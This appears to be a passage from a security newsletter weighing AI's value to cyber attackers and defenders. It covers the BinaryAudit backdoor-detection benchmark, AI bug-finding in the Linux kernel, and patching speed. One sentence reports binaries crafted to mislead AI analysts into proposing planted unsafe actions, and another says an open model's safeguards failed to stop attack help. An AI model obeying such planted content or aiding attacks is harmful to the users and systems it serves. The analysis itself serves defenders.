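AISI's figures suggest that limits on access to a closed model can't keep its abilities from attackers forever, but do give defenders several months to use the best models before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. This is a weaker claim than Uren's argument in the June newsletter *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier and made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos.

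Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities in 2027. Astra came out in early September 2026, so a gap of 4 to 7 months projects to a match between early January and early April. But AISI measured that gap against models that predate the jump in ability with Mythos and GPT-5.5, and it warns that open models may not repeat the jump as quickly. When British and American government testers later examined Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

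### Looking for backdoors

Defenders can use the same skills to check programs before running them. BinaryAudit, the benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 found the planted backdoor in a web server, tests this. Grabowski and colleagues added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled the programs and asked agents whether each file was malicious and where the backdoor began. A skilled analyst could find backdoors like these without much trouble.

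The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49%. One of its failures shows that finding the right code isn't always enough. The researchers had changed dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command contained in a certain kind of message. Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that the code ran commands, but decided this was probably a normal feature and moved on without checking where the commands came from.

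Agents also raised false alarms, reporting a backdoor or another problem 28% of the time on clean programs. Gemini 3 Pro described in detail how an attacker could run commands through a setting for the lifetime of stored data, but the source code shows that the program only reads the setting as a number.

False alarms matter a lot because hardly any programs contain a backdoor. Suppose a company checks 10,000 programs, ten of which have one. A tool that finds 49% of backdoors and wrongly flags 28% of clean programs would produce about five correct alerts and 2,800 false ones. An analyst would have to investigate about 570 alerts for each real backdoor it found. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, which would produce fewer than 0.1 false alerts on average in the same check.

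The 28% is an average over models, and some do much better. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that a version of GPT-5.2 Codex finds 46% of backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro finds 49% with a 17% false alarm rate. The GPT model would be far more useful to most companies, although it finds slightly fewer backdoors. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and to be reasonably confident of a false alarm rate below 0.001%, you would need to test about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

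The best detection score on that page was still 49% in late November. The page lists mostly models from 2025 and early 2026, so it is a poor guide to the newest ones. Astra's results on SRE-Bench suggest that it would understand these programs much better. But those results don't measure how well it can tell that a program is clean, because on SRE-Bench the agent knows there is something to find.

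An attacker can also write a binary to mislead the agent reading it. In *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), two models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 such cases.

### Bug reports for the kernel

Greg Kroah-Hartman, the second most senior developer of the Linux kernel, uses AI to find bugs in it. His tool, gkh_clanker_t1000, runs a language model on a desktop computer, so it doesn't need an AI company's service. Phoronix's *The New Linux Kernel AI Bot Uncovering Bugs Is A Local LLM* counted nearly two dozen fixes that developers had merged into the main kernel within a few weeks of 7 April. The fixes covered sound, input devices, file sharing, graphics and other areas.

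These finished repairs are better evidence of useful work than a list of crashes. Kroah-Hartman hadn't yet described the software in detail, and the number of merged fixes doesn't show how many suggestions he rejected or how serious the bugs were. He also knows the kernel extremely well and can judge a suggestion before anyone else has to read it.

Most people who report bugs can't fix them, so maintainers have to reproduce the problem, decide whether it affects security, write or check a fix and get it into the versions people use. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports partly because of worthless AI-generated ones. AI-generated reports have also added to the backlog on the kernel's security list.

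Better agents won't necessarily shorten that backlog. Suppose a team gets 50 reports a week and needs an hour to check each one and eight hours to fix each real bug. If five of the reports are real, the team has 90 hours of work. If better agents raise that to 40 real bugs, it has 370 hours. The second set of reports is much more valuable, but only if somebody has time to fix the bugs. Until then, they remain in the kernel, and an attacker with a similar agent may find them too.

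Agents could also fix some of the bugs. On Live-kBench, however, they were much better at stopping a crash than at matching the developers' fix, so someone would still have to review each patch.

### Who gains first, and who gains more?

Attackers need only one way in, which is the main reason to expect them to gain first. If an agent can break into only 2% of company networks, someone who tries 100 has an 87% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). At Zero Energy's typical cost of $168 a run, the 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. Attackers can also accept unreliable tools, while a faulty patch may stop a defender's business from running.

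Defenders can use each discovery more widely than attackers can. A developer who fixes a flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, and an attacker who relied on it has to find another flaw. Developers can also search their code before they release it, and they know how the system is supposed to work. If they find flaws faster than they add new ones, they should gain more than attackers in the long run. That isn't guaranteed, since AI also helps people write more code, which may contain new flaws.

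How much these skills help each side probably depends most on how quickly defenders install patches. Attackers can work from a published patch, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Android test, where a successful attack took a median of 14 hours. At that speed, a company that installed the fix within six hours would usually be safe before the attack was ready, while one that took two weeks would be exposed for more than 13 days. Most of the patches in that study never led to a working attack, but a company can't easily tell in advance which ones will. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws in systems exposed to the internet within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch.

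The developer of closed-source software has the source code, which is an advantage over an attacker who has only the binary. The security company XBOW found Mythos particularly strong at analysing source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The results on SRE-Bench suggest that the developer's advantage is shrinking as agents get better at reading stripped programs. Customers benefit from this advantage only if the developer looks for flaws, and they usually can't fix the program themselves.

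Cheaper computing helps both sides, but it helps attackers more directly. They can use it to make more attempts, while defenders who search more code for the same money then have to pay people to review the results, test the fixes and install them. Cheap agents therefore help defenders most where review, testing and installation are already fast.

Defenders also have better access for now, because AI companies can give them strong models with fewer restrictions while open-weight models catch up. A head start of 4 to 7 months is much more useful to a company that patches within hours than to a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated for years.

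This indirect evidence suggests that attackers will probably gain first against organisations that are slow to patch, while large software developers with early access have the best chance of gaining an advantage over attackers. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but the use of AI in these attacks doesn't show what the attackers could have done without it.
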